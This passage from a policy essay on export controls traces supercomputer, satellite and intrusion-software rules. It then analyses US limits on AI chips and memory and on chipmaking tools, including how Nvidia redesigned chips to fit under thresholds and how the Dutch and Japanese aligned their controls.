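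The new limits cut the number of computer export licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was civilian, sometimes without information that only the government had. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine over 17 computers that had gone to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the institute returned it in 1997.

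In November 1997 Congress tightened the rules by requiring exporters to give ten days' notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Officials also had to check on the computer after delivery. The President could raise the threshold, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months, a long delay when chip speeds could double in little more than a year.

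By 1999 the limit of 2,000 MTOPS was hard to defend because consumer machines were reaching it. Intel, IBM, Dell, Apple and other computer companies were lobbying against it, and one of their representatives told senators that "yesterday's supercomputer has become today's laptop" (Shiver, 1999, *Computer Firms Push for Relaxing Export Curbs*). At a White House briefing that July, Podesta said that a mail-order laptop would pass the limit by the autumn, and Daley showed reporters a PlayStation that the old rules would have controlled by the holiday season (*Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley*, 1999). Apple's Power Mac G4 was also over the limit, and Apple advertised the fact. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*, the company could export the machine freely again only when the government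 raised the limit in early 2000.

The industry influenced the new numbers as well as the decision to change them. The New York Times (1999) reported that computer companies had proposed the 12,300 figure. The companies also wanted the limit to rise automatically with the market, but the Defense Department insisted that people judge the security effects of each increase.

The companies' evidence on foreign availability was weaker. Their coalition named eight overseas manufacturers that already made equipment above 2,000 MTOPS, and estimated that foreign firms would sell nearly 800,000 such computers in 1999. But six months earlier, GAO had found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market for high-performance computers, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to America's. It concluded that third-tier countries could not readily get machines above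 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

Both sides could be largely right, because a control can fail even without a foreign rival. Intel's Pentium III ran at nearly 1,200 MTOPS, just under the separate limit for single chips, so a manufacturer abroad could freely import two and build a computer above the 2,000 MTOPS limit. American machines were also reaching buyers through so many resellers that officials could not track them. The value of the sales at stake is uncertain. The White House estimated that unchanged rules would cost American firms nearly $4 billion over four years. But all licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to only $35 million in fiscal year 2004, when the limit was so high that few sales needed a licence.

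Officials had more trouble saying what the limit protected. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) conceded that there was no definitive line between militarily useful computing power and the rest. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said that the United States had designed its stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine. Computing power mattered more for simulating nuclear weapons. In 1998 the Energy Department found that faster computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a test ban. It also found that India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had data from recent tests. Some computers below the new limit were therefore useful to weapons designers but too common to control.

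Clusters made the problem worse, because engineers could connect many ordinary computers and divide a calculation among them. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) noted that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licence limit for a single machine was 28,000. One Indian facility on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said that clusters were harder to run than to build, so they were not perfect substitutes for single machines. Still, a limit on individual machines could not stop a determined buyer with competent engineers from building a cluster that exceeded it.

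In *CCRE Welcomes Update of Computer Export Thresholds*, the industry's lobby, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, applauded one of the White House's increases but called it a short-term fix, saying advances in technology would soon make the new limits obsolete. President Clinton tripled the August 2000 limit five months after announcing it. He said he would rather end the controls, but the 1997 law required them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's computer provisions.

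BIS finally replaced MTOPS in April 2006, more than ten years after the Stanford authors had called it a poor benchmark. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure overstated the scientific power of cheap processors by as much as a factor of two, because it counted operations on short numbers. The new one, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75. A vector machine therefore needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a cluster of ordinary processors above 2.5 trillion. (Short numbers matter again in AI, and the current chip limits count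 them.)

BIS chose a threshold of 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters already appeared on a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) objected that officials had not documented how they derived the number from that evidence. Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that military uses were too numerous and changed too fast for the full assessment that the law required. GAO had made similar complaints about the earlier increases. Officials could tell from ordinary products that a limit was too low, but to set the next one they needed to know what adversaries would do with the machines. The government never produced a full account of those uses.

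### Satellites, 1999 to 2014

By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. That February, a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral helped review the accident and passed findings to China without a licence. Hughes, another American manufacturer, faced similar allegations over an earlier crash. Critics feared that advice on making rockets more reliable would also improve Chinese missiles.

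The House set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate, but Congress acted before the committee's public report appeared in May 1999. An October 1998 law returned satellites and their parts to the munitions list, effective 15 March 1999. It also took away the President's power to remove them from the list, so only Congress could do so.

Munitions status affected more than launches in China. American engineers needed government approval to discuss technical details with foreign customers, even in allied countries. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a single controlled American component could also bring a whole foreign satellite under US control, whereas the Commerce Department's rules usually exempted foreign products with only a small share of American content. European manufacturers therefore had a reason to remove every American part,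 including minor ones that posed little risk.

According to industry figures, the American share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to around 40 per cent in the following decade. In a government survey published in 2007, American space companies said export controls had cost them more than $2 billion in foreign sales over four years. Their estimate may be unreliable, because they wanted the rules changed and could not be certain why each customer had gone elsewhere.

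Other causes also contributed to the fall in market share. Demand for satellites collapsed after the telecoms boom ended in 2000, while European manufacturers merged into stronger competitors and had government support. The market was also small. In a year with 20 large orders, a single contract shifts the share of orders by five percentage points. The fall alone therefore can't show how much damage the control did.

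The behaviour of foreign firms is better evidence. The French-Italian manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space redesigned a satellite without ITAR-controlled parts and advertised it as "ITAR-free". In 2007 China launched one of these satellites on its own rocket, which American rules would have prevented if it had contained controlled parts. Replacing working components costs money, and a company will do it only if it expects customers to care. The advertising suggested that the control was creating a market for substitutes.

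The "ITAR-free" label turned out to be partly wrong. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million settlement over exports of controlled electronics that it had treated as free of ITAR restrictions, and Thales abandoned the product line. Foreign manufacturers had found it harder to do without American parts than they claimed, but their efforts showed that the control was driving investment away from those parts.

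In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. In January 2013 Congress restored the President's power to take them off the list. The departments issued new rules in May 2014, and most took effect that November. But the most sensitive spacecraft stayed on the munitions list, and the ban on exports to China remained, so the change helped American firms mainly in allied and neutral markets.

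### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2017

Spyware is harder for officials to identify than a satellite, because it uses many of the same techniques as the tools that defend against it. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls on "intrusion software". They were responding to reports that companies such as Gamma, which sold the FinFisher spyware, and Italy's Hacking Team had supplied governments that spied on dissidents.

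To count as intrusion software, a program had to meet two conditions. It had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal path of another program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. The drafters controlled systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, because the controls might then have applied to people whose devices were infected.

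This last category caused most of the trouble. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's browser. To prove the flaw is serious, she writes a short program that gets past the browser's protections and runs a command. Her program fits the definition, and her explanation of how to build it could count as controlled technology. Sending that explanation to the German company might require a licence, even though the company needs it to fix the flaw. The definition applied whether or not the system's owner had agreed to the intrusion, and regardless of whether the researcher wanted to protect users or spy on them.

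EU countries began applying the text at the end of 2014 with relatively little protest. The American proposal of May 2015 was stricter. BIS wanted a licence for every destination except Canada, and planned to refuse most applications for products that could use "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences for ordinary security work. Its engineers discussed flaws with colleagues of many nationalities, and under the deemed export rule a conversation inside the United States could count as an export.

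These comments were persuasive because the experts could match each step of a routine task to the words of the rule. BIS didn't have to trust a forecast of lost sales, as it had with computers and satellites. There was also some evidence from Japan, which had adopted the Wassenaar text. In autumn 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal difficulty of moving the winning exploits out of the country.

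The critics had shown that the definition was too broad, but not that spyware exports needed no control. In July 2015, while the comment period was still open, hackers published internal emails from Hacking Team that showed the company's dealings with repressive governments, including Sudan's. Italy withdrew the company's general export licence the next year. Some human-rights groups therefore wanted governments to keep the rule but narrow it.

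BIS never put its 2015 proposal into force. After members of both parties in Congress objected, the Commerce Department announced in March 2016 that the United States would try to renegotiate the text. The American delegation brought in outside specialists, including Katie Moussouris, who had run programmes that pay researchers to report flaws. The other participating countries accepted only small changes in 2016. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt ordinary software updates and technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the software control to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The United States did not apply the revised controls until March 2022.

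| Case | Who objected | Evidence | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba-Kongsberg | A trading-company insider, then US officials and Congress | Milling machines sold under a false description | Tighter Japanese law and US sanctions | About five years from the first shipment |
| Supercomputers | Computer companies; GAO and other reviewers also criticised the measure | Laptops and clusters faster than the limit | Repeated increases, then a new measure | Three and a half years from the 1996 limits to the 1999 increase; ten from the Stanford study to the new measure |
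| Satellites | Manufacturers, later the Defense and State Departments | Falling market share and "ITAR-free" products | Most commercial satellites left the munitions list; the China ban stayed | Over 15 years |
| Intrusion software | Security researchers and technology companies | Routine tasks that fitted the definition | Exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks | Four years to the new text, eight to its use in the US |

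## Choosing which chips to control and where to set the limit

BIS controls AI chips by numbers that a manufacturer publishes or can calculate. Officials can't simply forbid exports of "chips that can train advanced AI", because enough processors of any kind can train a model, given enough time. The main AI limits apply to each chip, whereas the supercomputer limits of the 1990s applied to a whole machine. A server needs a licence if even one of its chips reaches the limit, but a warehouse full of slightly weaker chips doesn't need one under those limits.

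The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the first limits by what China could do with the computing power. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists weapons design, faster military decisions and mass surveillance. One commenter objected that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, depend on advanced chips. It didn't say how much computing power this requires, an omission GAO had also found in the supercomputer limits.

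### Speed, links, memory and density

Training a model and running it depend on different features of a chip. To train a large model, engineers divide the work among thousands of chips, which repeatedly exchange results. Calculating speed matters most, and fast links keep the chips from waiting for one another. A trained model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's weights from memory. When the chip serves only a few users, it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

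A limit on calculating speed covers the best chips for training models, and a seller can check whether a chip exceeds it by reading the data sheet. It doesn't cover chips that calculate slowly but read memory quickly, which can still run models well. It also doesn't stop a buyer from combining many slower chips.

Link speed distinguishes chips meant for large clusters from those meant for a single workstation. It is a poor measure of how well one chip runs a small model, and a manufacturer can reduce it without changing anything else. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, is a better measure of how well a chip runs models, though it poorly predicts training performance. A limit on performance density, or calculating speed per square millimetre of silicon, covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. On its own, it would also cover chips too small to matter,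 so the rule needs a minimum speed too.

Chips' calculating speed has been growing faster than their memory bandwidth. Between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its later B200, calculating speed rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Calculating speed has therefore become a worse guide to how well a chip runs models.

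### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

In October 2022 a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met two conditions. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, also had to be at least 4,800.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip works on. AI developers often use numbers with fewer bits, because models lose little accuracy and the chip can process more of them at once. A chip typically performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying the rate by the bit length gives about the same score for both. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If the formats give different scores, the highest score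 counts.

Sellers have to calculate a chip's score from its speed on "dense" calculations. Many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting speed, which is up to twice as high. A score based on the advertised speed can therefore be double the legal figure.

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links carry exactly 600 GB/s. The match was probably deliberate. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, a government letter in August 2022 had required it to get a licence to send China the A100, the newer H100 or any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both speed and links.

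Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 whose links carried only 400 GB/s. It still scored 4,992 but didn't meet the link condition, so it needed no licence. Nvidia then slowed the H100's links in the same way to make the H800, which was also legal to sell even though it scored more than three times the speed limit.

Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can hide much of the delay by having chips send results while they calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS had concluded by October 2023 that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

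### October 2023: total processing performance and density

BIS dropped the link condition in its October 2023 rule, as National Law Review noted. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the condition, but the new limits don't include it. The rule also replaced the old score, because commenters had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation".

The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), counts multiply-accumulates. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what it does when it trains or runs a model. Manufacturers conventionally count this as two operations, so the formula is:

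TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The A100 performs 156 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its old score. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors used in modern processors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0.

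BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a company cuts a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres into three equal parts. Each part has a TPP of only 1,600, but its density is still 6.0, so the new rule catches it. The limits for data-centre chips going to China were:

| TPP | Density | What the seller had to do |
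|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS, which had 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS, which had 25 days to object |
| Anything else | | Nothing under these limits |

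BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, if their TPP was below 4,800. Above that, sellers could use the notification procedure.

The table below applies both rules to five Nvidia chips. The speeds, links and memory bandwidths are Nvidia's published figures for the 80-gigabyte A100 and the server versions of the other four. The H100, H200 and H20 each have a silicon area of 814 square millimetres.

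| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillions a second) | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Caught | Caught |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | Passed | Caught |
| H100 | 989 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Caught | Caught |
| H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Would have been caught | Caught |
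| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Would have passed | Passed |

The A800 became subject to the controls in 2023 because its TPP was above 4,800 and its slower links no longer exempted it. Nvidia designed the H20 for the new limits. For a chip the size of the H20, the density limit of 3.2 corresponds to a TPP of about 2,600, so the 2,400 TPP limit applied first. The H20's TPP was 1.3 per cent below that limit.

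Nvidia planned two other chips for China at the same time, each just under a different limit. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of 3.1, just below the density limit of 3.2. The L2 had a density of about 5.2, but its TPP was only about 1,540, and no density limit applied to chips with a TPP below 1,600.

The November 2026 limit for data centres with Chinese customers is 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 750 H100s or H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports this calculation by TechCrunch, which is consistent with the TPP figures above.

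### Why the H20 could still run models well

The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's calculating speed but reads its memory about 19 per cent faster. To produce one token, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. This takes the H20 at least 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21, so for a single user the H20 can produce at most 57 tokens a second and the H100 at most 48.

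The calculations take far less time. Each token requires about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total. Using 8-bit numbers, the H20 can perform these in about half a millisecond and the H100 in less than a tenth of a millisecond. The H100's faster calculation makes little difference because both chips spend most of their time reading memory.

The H20's advantage disappears when many people use the model at once. A chip can read the weights once and use them to produce a token for every user, so adding users increases the calculations but not the reading. In this example, the H20 reaches its maximum calculating speed at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at almost 300. With 300 users, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. It is also much faster at processing a long document before the model starts to answer.

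These are upper limits, because a chip also has to read a record of each user's conversation. *RPU* (2026), a paper that proposes a processor built around memory bandwidth, adds that current systems struggle to use all their bandwidth when they serve only a few users. Both problems affect the H100 as well as the H20, so they don't change the comparison much.

The H20 was therefore poorly suited to training a large model from scratch but well suited to running models, especially for small numbers of users. This distinction matters less than it did when BIS wrote the rule, because developers now train reasoning models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, and the H20 can generate those answers well.

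In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

### December 2024: controlling the memory itself

AI processors get most of their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. A Chinese company that designs its own AI processor also needs HBM, but the limits on processors did not cover memory bought separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) closed this gap with a control that took effect on 2 December.

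The control on memory uses its own measure of density, the memory's bandwidth in GB/s divided by its area in square millimetres. It applies to memory with a density above 2 (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*). For example, a stack with an area of 100 square millimetres and a bandwidth of 400 GB/s has a density of 4, so it is subject to the control.

Memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per square millimetre can qualify for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country and must not have an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. A 100-square-millimetre stack is controlled if its bandwidth exceeds 200 GB/s, but it can qualify for the exception if its bandwidth is below 330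 GB/s.

The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covers only memory sold separately, so it didn't stop Nvidia from selling the H20, which came with 96 gigabytes of HBM already attached. The control targeted Chinese chip designers, who would have to find another supplier or use slower memory.

They could also design chips that don't use HBM, but a large model would then need many more chips. Groq, an American company, makes a processor that keeps data in memory on the chip and reads it at about 80,000 GB/s, 20 times as fast as the H20. However, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the capacity of that memory at only hundreds of megabytes. If each chip held 250 megabytes, the 70-gigabyte model would need 280 of them.

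### Redesigning chips to fit the limit

Companies first resisted the AI chip controls by lawfully redesigning their chips. Nvidia confirmed in early November 2022 that it was selling the redesigned A800, one month after the rule and about two and a half months after the government's letter. The H800 followed in March 2023, more than five months after the rule.

BIS announced its new limits on 17 October 2023. Details of the H20 reached the press within a month, and distributors in China were taking orders by early February 2024. Nvidia also sold a gaming card, the RTX 4090, with a TPP above 4,800. In late December 2023, it released a slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

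Nvidia could move this quickly because it didn't have to design new silicon. It could slow the links between chips, disable part of an existing processor, or do both. The government took much longer to respond. BIS took a year to restrict the A800 and H800, and almost 18 months passed between the October 2023 rule and the letter on the H20. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would control it the next day.

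The delay gave Chinese buyers about a year to lawfully buy the A800 and H800, which were almost as good for training as the chips BIS had restricted. BIS had rejected a six-month wait before its 2022 rule took effect, partly because it would have given those buyers time to stockpile.

Whether a redesigned chip defeats a control depends on what performance the buyer loses. Nvidia cut the A800's link speed by a third but left its calculating speed unchanged, so BIS had good reason to call such chips workarounds. A buyer needed almost seven H20s to match the calculating speed of one H100, along with extra electricity, space and networking. The October 2023 limits therefore made training in China more expensive, even though Nvidia designed the H20 to fit them. They failed to restrict the running of models because none of them covered memory bandwidth.

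A company can reasonably argue that it may sell any chip that falls below a published limit. A vaguer standard could discourage companies from redesigning chips to fit under the limit, but sellers would then have to guess which products it covered. In 2023, BIS instead required companies to notify it before exporting chips somewhat below its main limits, so that officials could examine a redesigned product before it shipped. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the notification limits.

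Companies also influence how BIS measures chips. After the 2022 rule, BIS consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, about revising the limits, and worked closely with one committee on the definition of TPP. In 2023 it asked the public how to exempt more chips that were unlikely to be useful for training large AI systems. BIS needs this help because manufacturers know their products best, but they also have a commercial interest in where the limit is set.

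The limits are harder to apply when a factory makes chips to someone else's design, because the designer could understate a chip's performance to the factory. In its January 2025 revision of the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) told factories to presume that certain advanced chips were over the main limit unless they could show otherwise. The November 2026 rule left factories and packaging companies with fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

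### A fixed limit, a sliding one or one tied to China's own chips

Until BIS changes a fixed limit, the gap between the chips that American and Chinese buyers can get grows as new chips get faster. In 2022 the limit of 4,800 was 96 per cent of the A100's TPP. If the B200 is seven times as fast as the A100, the same limit is about 14 per cent of the B200's TPP.

Jake Sullivan, the Biden administration's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States could no longer use a "sliding scale" that kept it only a couple of generations ahead, and should keep as large a lead as possible. One commenter replied that the country would struggle to keep its lead if it alienated its allies and stopped companies from selling consumer technology abroad. BIS defended the fixed limits but said it would review them regularly.

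A fixed limit is also easy for sellers to apply, but ordinary products eventually reach it, as laptops did with the supercomputer limit. BIS anticipated this when it exempted non-data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800, but the RTX 4090 was already above that. If the limit stays the same, more gaming cards will exceed it with each generation.

A sliding limit rises with the performance of the best chips on the market. Suppose BIS set it at 15 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's leading chip. When that chip was the H100, the limit would have been about 2,370, almost exactly the H20's TPP. With the B200, it would rise to about 5,200, and the A100 would become legal to sell. Chinese buyers would remain behind by the same proportion, American companies would keep some of their business, and the rule would be less likely to cover consumer goods.

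The objection to a sliding limit is that some dangers depend on the absolute amount of computing power. If a certain amount is enough to design a weapon or train a model that finds flaws in software, it will still be enough when faster chips come out. A sliding limit would eventually let China buy that amount cheaply. It would also let a chip company raise the limit by releasing a faster product.

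BIS can also move a limit through its licensing policy, without changing the definition of a controlled chip. In January 2026 it began to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, which include the H200. The new TPP limit is more than four times the original, but BIS can still refuse any particular sale.

The third option is to set the limit just above what China can make for itself. This applies the foreign availability argument to a numerical limit, and it fits the legal requirement that controls go only as far as necessary. BIS used similar reasoning in 2023 when it said its list-based controls covered "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed but China did not make.

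This limit is the hardest to set, because officials would need to know both how fast China's chips are and how many it can make. A Chinese company might announce a processor that matches the A100 but be able to make only a small fraction of what the country's AI developers want. American sales would then add to China's total computing power even though a domestic equivalent existed. Nvidia has a commercial reason to describe Chinese competitors as strong, and Chinese companies may want to overstate their progress to investors or hide it from foreign officials. In 2023, BIS asked the public for evidence of Chinese capabilities, which suggests it wasn't confident in the evidence it had.

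A limit tied to Chinese production would also affect that production. Each time Chinese chips improved, the United States would allow exports of better American ones, which would compete for the same customers. That competition could slow China's chip industry, but it would give Chinese AI developers more computing power in the meantime. Officials would have to decide whether the industry's progress or the developers' added computing power worried them more.

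## Extending the controls abroad, and the controls other governments use

The United States ran into foreign availability when it restricted sales of American chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. Japanese companies made close substitutes for many of the tools, and a Dutch company made machines that no American firm could. A government in this position can claim legal power over goods that foreigners make or persuade other governments to adopt similar controls. The United States has done both, and has often used that legal power to press allies to agree to such controls.

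### How American law follows a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule became a major tool in the American campaign against Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could keep supplying Huawei because TSMC's chips contained too little American content to fall under US law. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology or tools. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

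BIS now has several versions of the rule, including one for advanced AI chips. Suppose TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese company builds it into a server for a data centre in Malaysia. The exporter works through four steps:

1. It classifies the item. The H200 is well over the TPP limit, so the chip falls under 3A090 and the server under 4A090.
2. It looks at how TSMC made the chip. The rule applies if the chip is a direct product of certain American software or technology, or if a major piece of equipment in the factory is. Advanced factories depend on American tools, so practically every advanced chip qualifies.
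3. It checks whether the rule covers the destination. For advanced AI chips the rule applies worldwide, and BIS kept it that way in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The server is therefore subject to the EAR even though it has never been in the United States.
4. It applies the ordinary licensing rules. The Malaysian buyer needs a licence. A German company in Frankfurt would not, but the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese company would.

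The United States can't inspect a factory in Taiwan as easily as one in Texas, but it can fine a foreign company or cut it off from American tools and customers. TSMC could not run its most advanced factories without American tools.

Specialists disagree about how the versions of the rule fit together. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a company it suspected of diverting AI chips to China, on the Entity List, but without the "footnote 4" label, which extends the controls on a listed company to a wider range of foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former official who had worked on export controls, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia processors because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the AI-chip version of the rule already covers those processors. If so, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

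The rule also affects companies in friendly countries. Since November 2026, factories anywhere have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the chips' designer as "approved" or "authorized". Designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized", so Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for any that BIS had not already approved.

### Lithography and the Dutch and Japanese controls

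American law has less hold over a machine that a foreign company designs and builds with few American parts. The most important example is the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon. It projects light through or off a patterned plate, and its optics shrink the image onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. A factory repeats this for dozens of layers. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

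line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the printing process. Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.3, they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and typically have an aperture of 0.33, so with the same k they can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

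Engineers can print finer lines with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by splitting one pattern among several exposures, but each exposure adds cost and must line up almost perfectly with the last. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make AI processors for Huawei. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40 per cent of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

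ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, and its only rival in immersion machines is Nikon of Japan. Much of the other equipment in a chip factory comes from Tokyo Electron in Japan and from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States.

The United States first dealt with ASML through diplomacy. During President Trump's first term, ASML was due to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which contained too little American content for the United States to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch prime minister, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine, according to Amuse on X's opinion newsletter *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*.

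After the American rules of October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict more tools. Their controls took effect about nine months later in Japan and eleven in the Netherlands, and they differ from the American ones:

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | October 2022, expanded several times | EUV machines blocked since 2019; immersion machines from September 2023 | July 2023 |
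| What they cover | Listed tools, and almost any American item going to an advanced Chinese chip factory | Listed tools | 23 types of tool |
| Destinations | Mainly China and other arms-embargoed countries | All countries outside the EU | All countries, with simpler terms for 42 partners |
| Citizens working abroad | Americans need a licence to support advanced Chinese factories | No general equivalent | No general equivalent |

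The Dutch rule of 2023 covered immersion lithography machines that could align successive exposures to within 1.5 nanometres. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) claimed control over machines with an alignment error of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese factories, however little American content they had. In September 2024 the Dutch government added those machines to its own control list. ASML announced that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export two of its older models.

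Amuse on X treats this as proof that American pressure gets allies to comply, but it may equally show that the Dutch wanted to take back decisions about a Dutch company. BIS gave other governments a similar incentive that December, when *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools but exempted countries including Japan and the Netherlands.

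Chinese chipmakers used the gaps and delays to stock up on equipment. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. By one estimate that Hindustan Times cites, they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

### The MATCH Act and the dispute over servicing

Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates, so a government can make the machines China already owns less useful by restricting this support. The October 2022 rules restricted it only in part. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its other engineers could continue.

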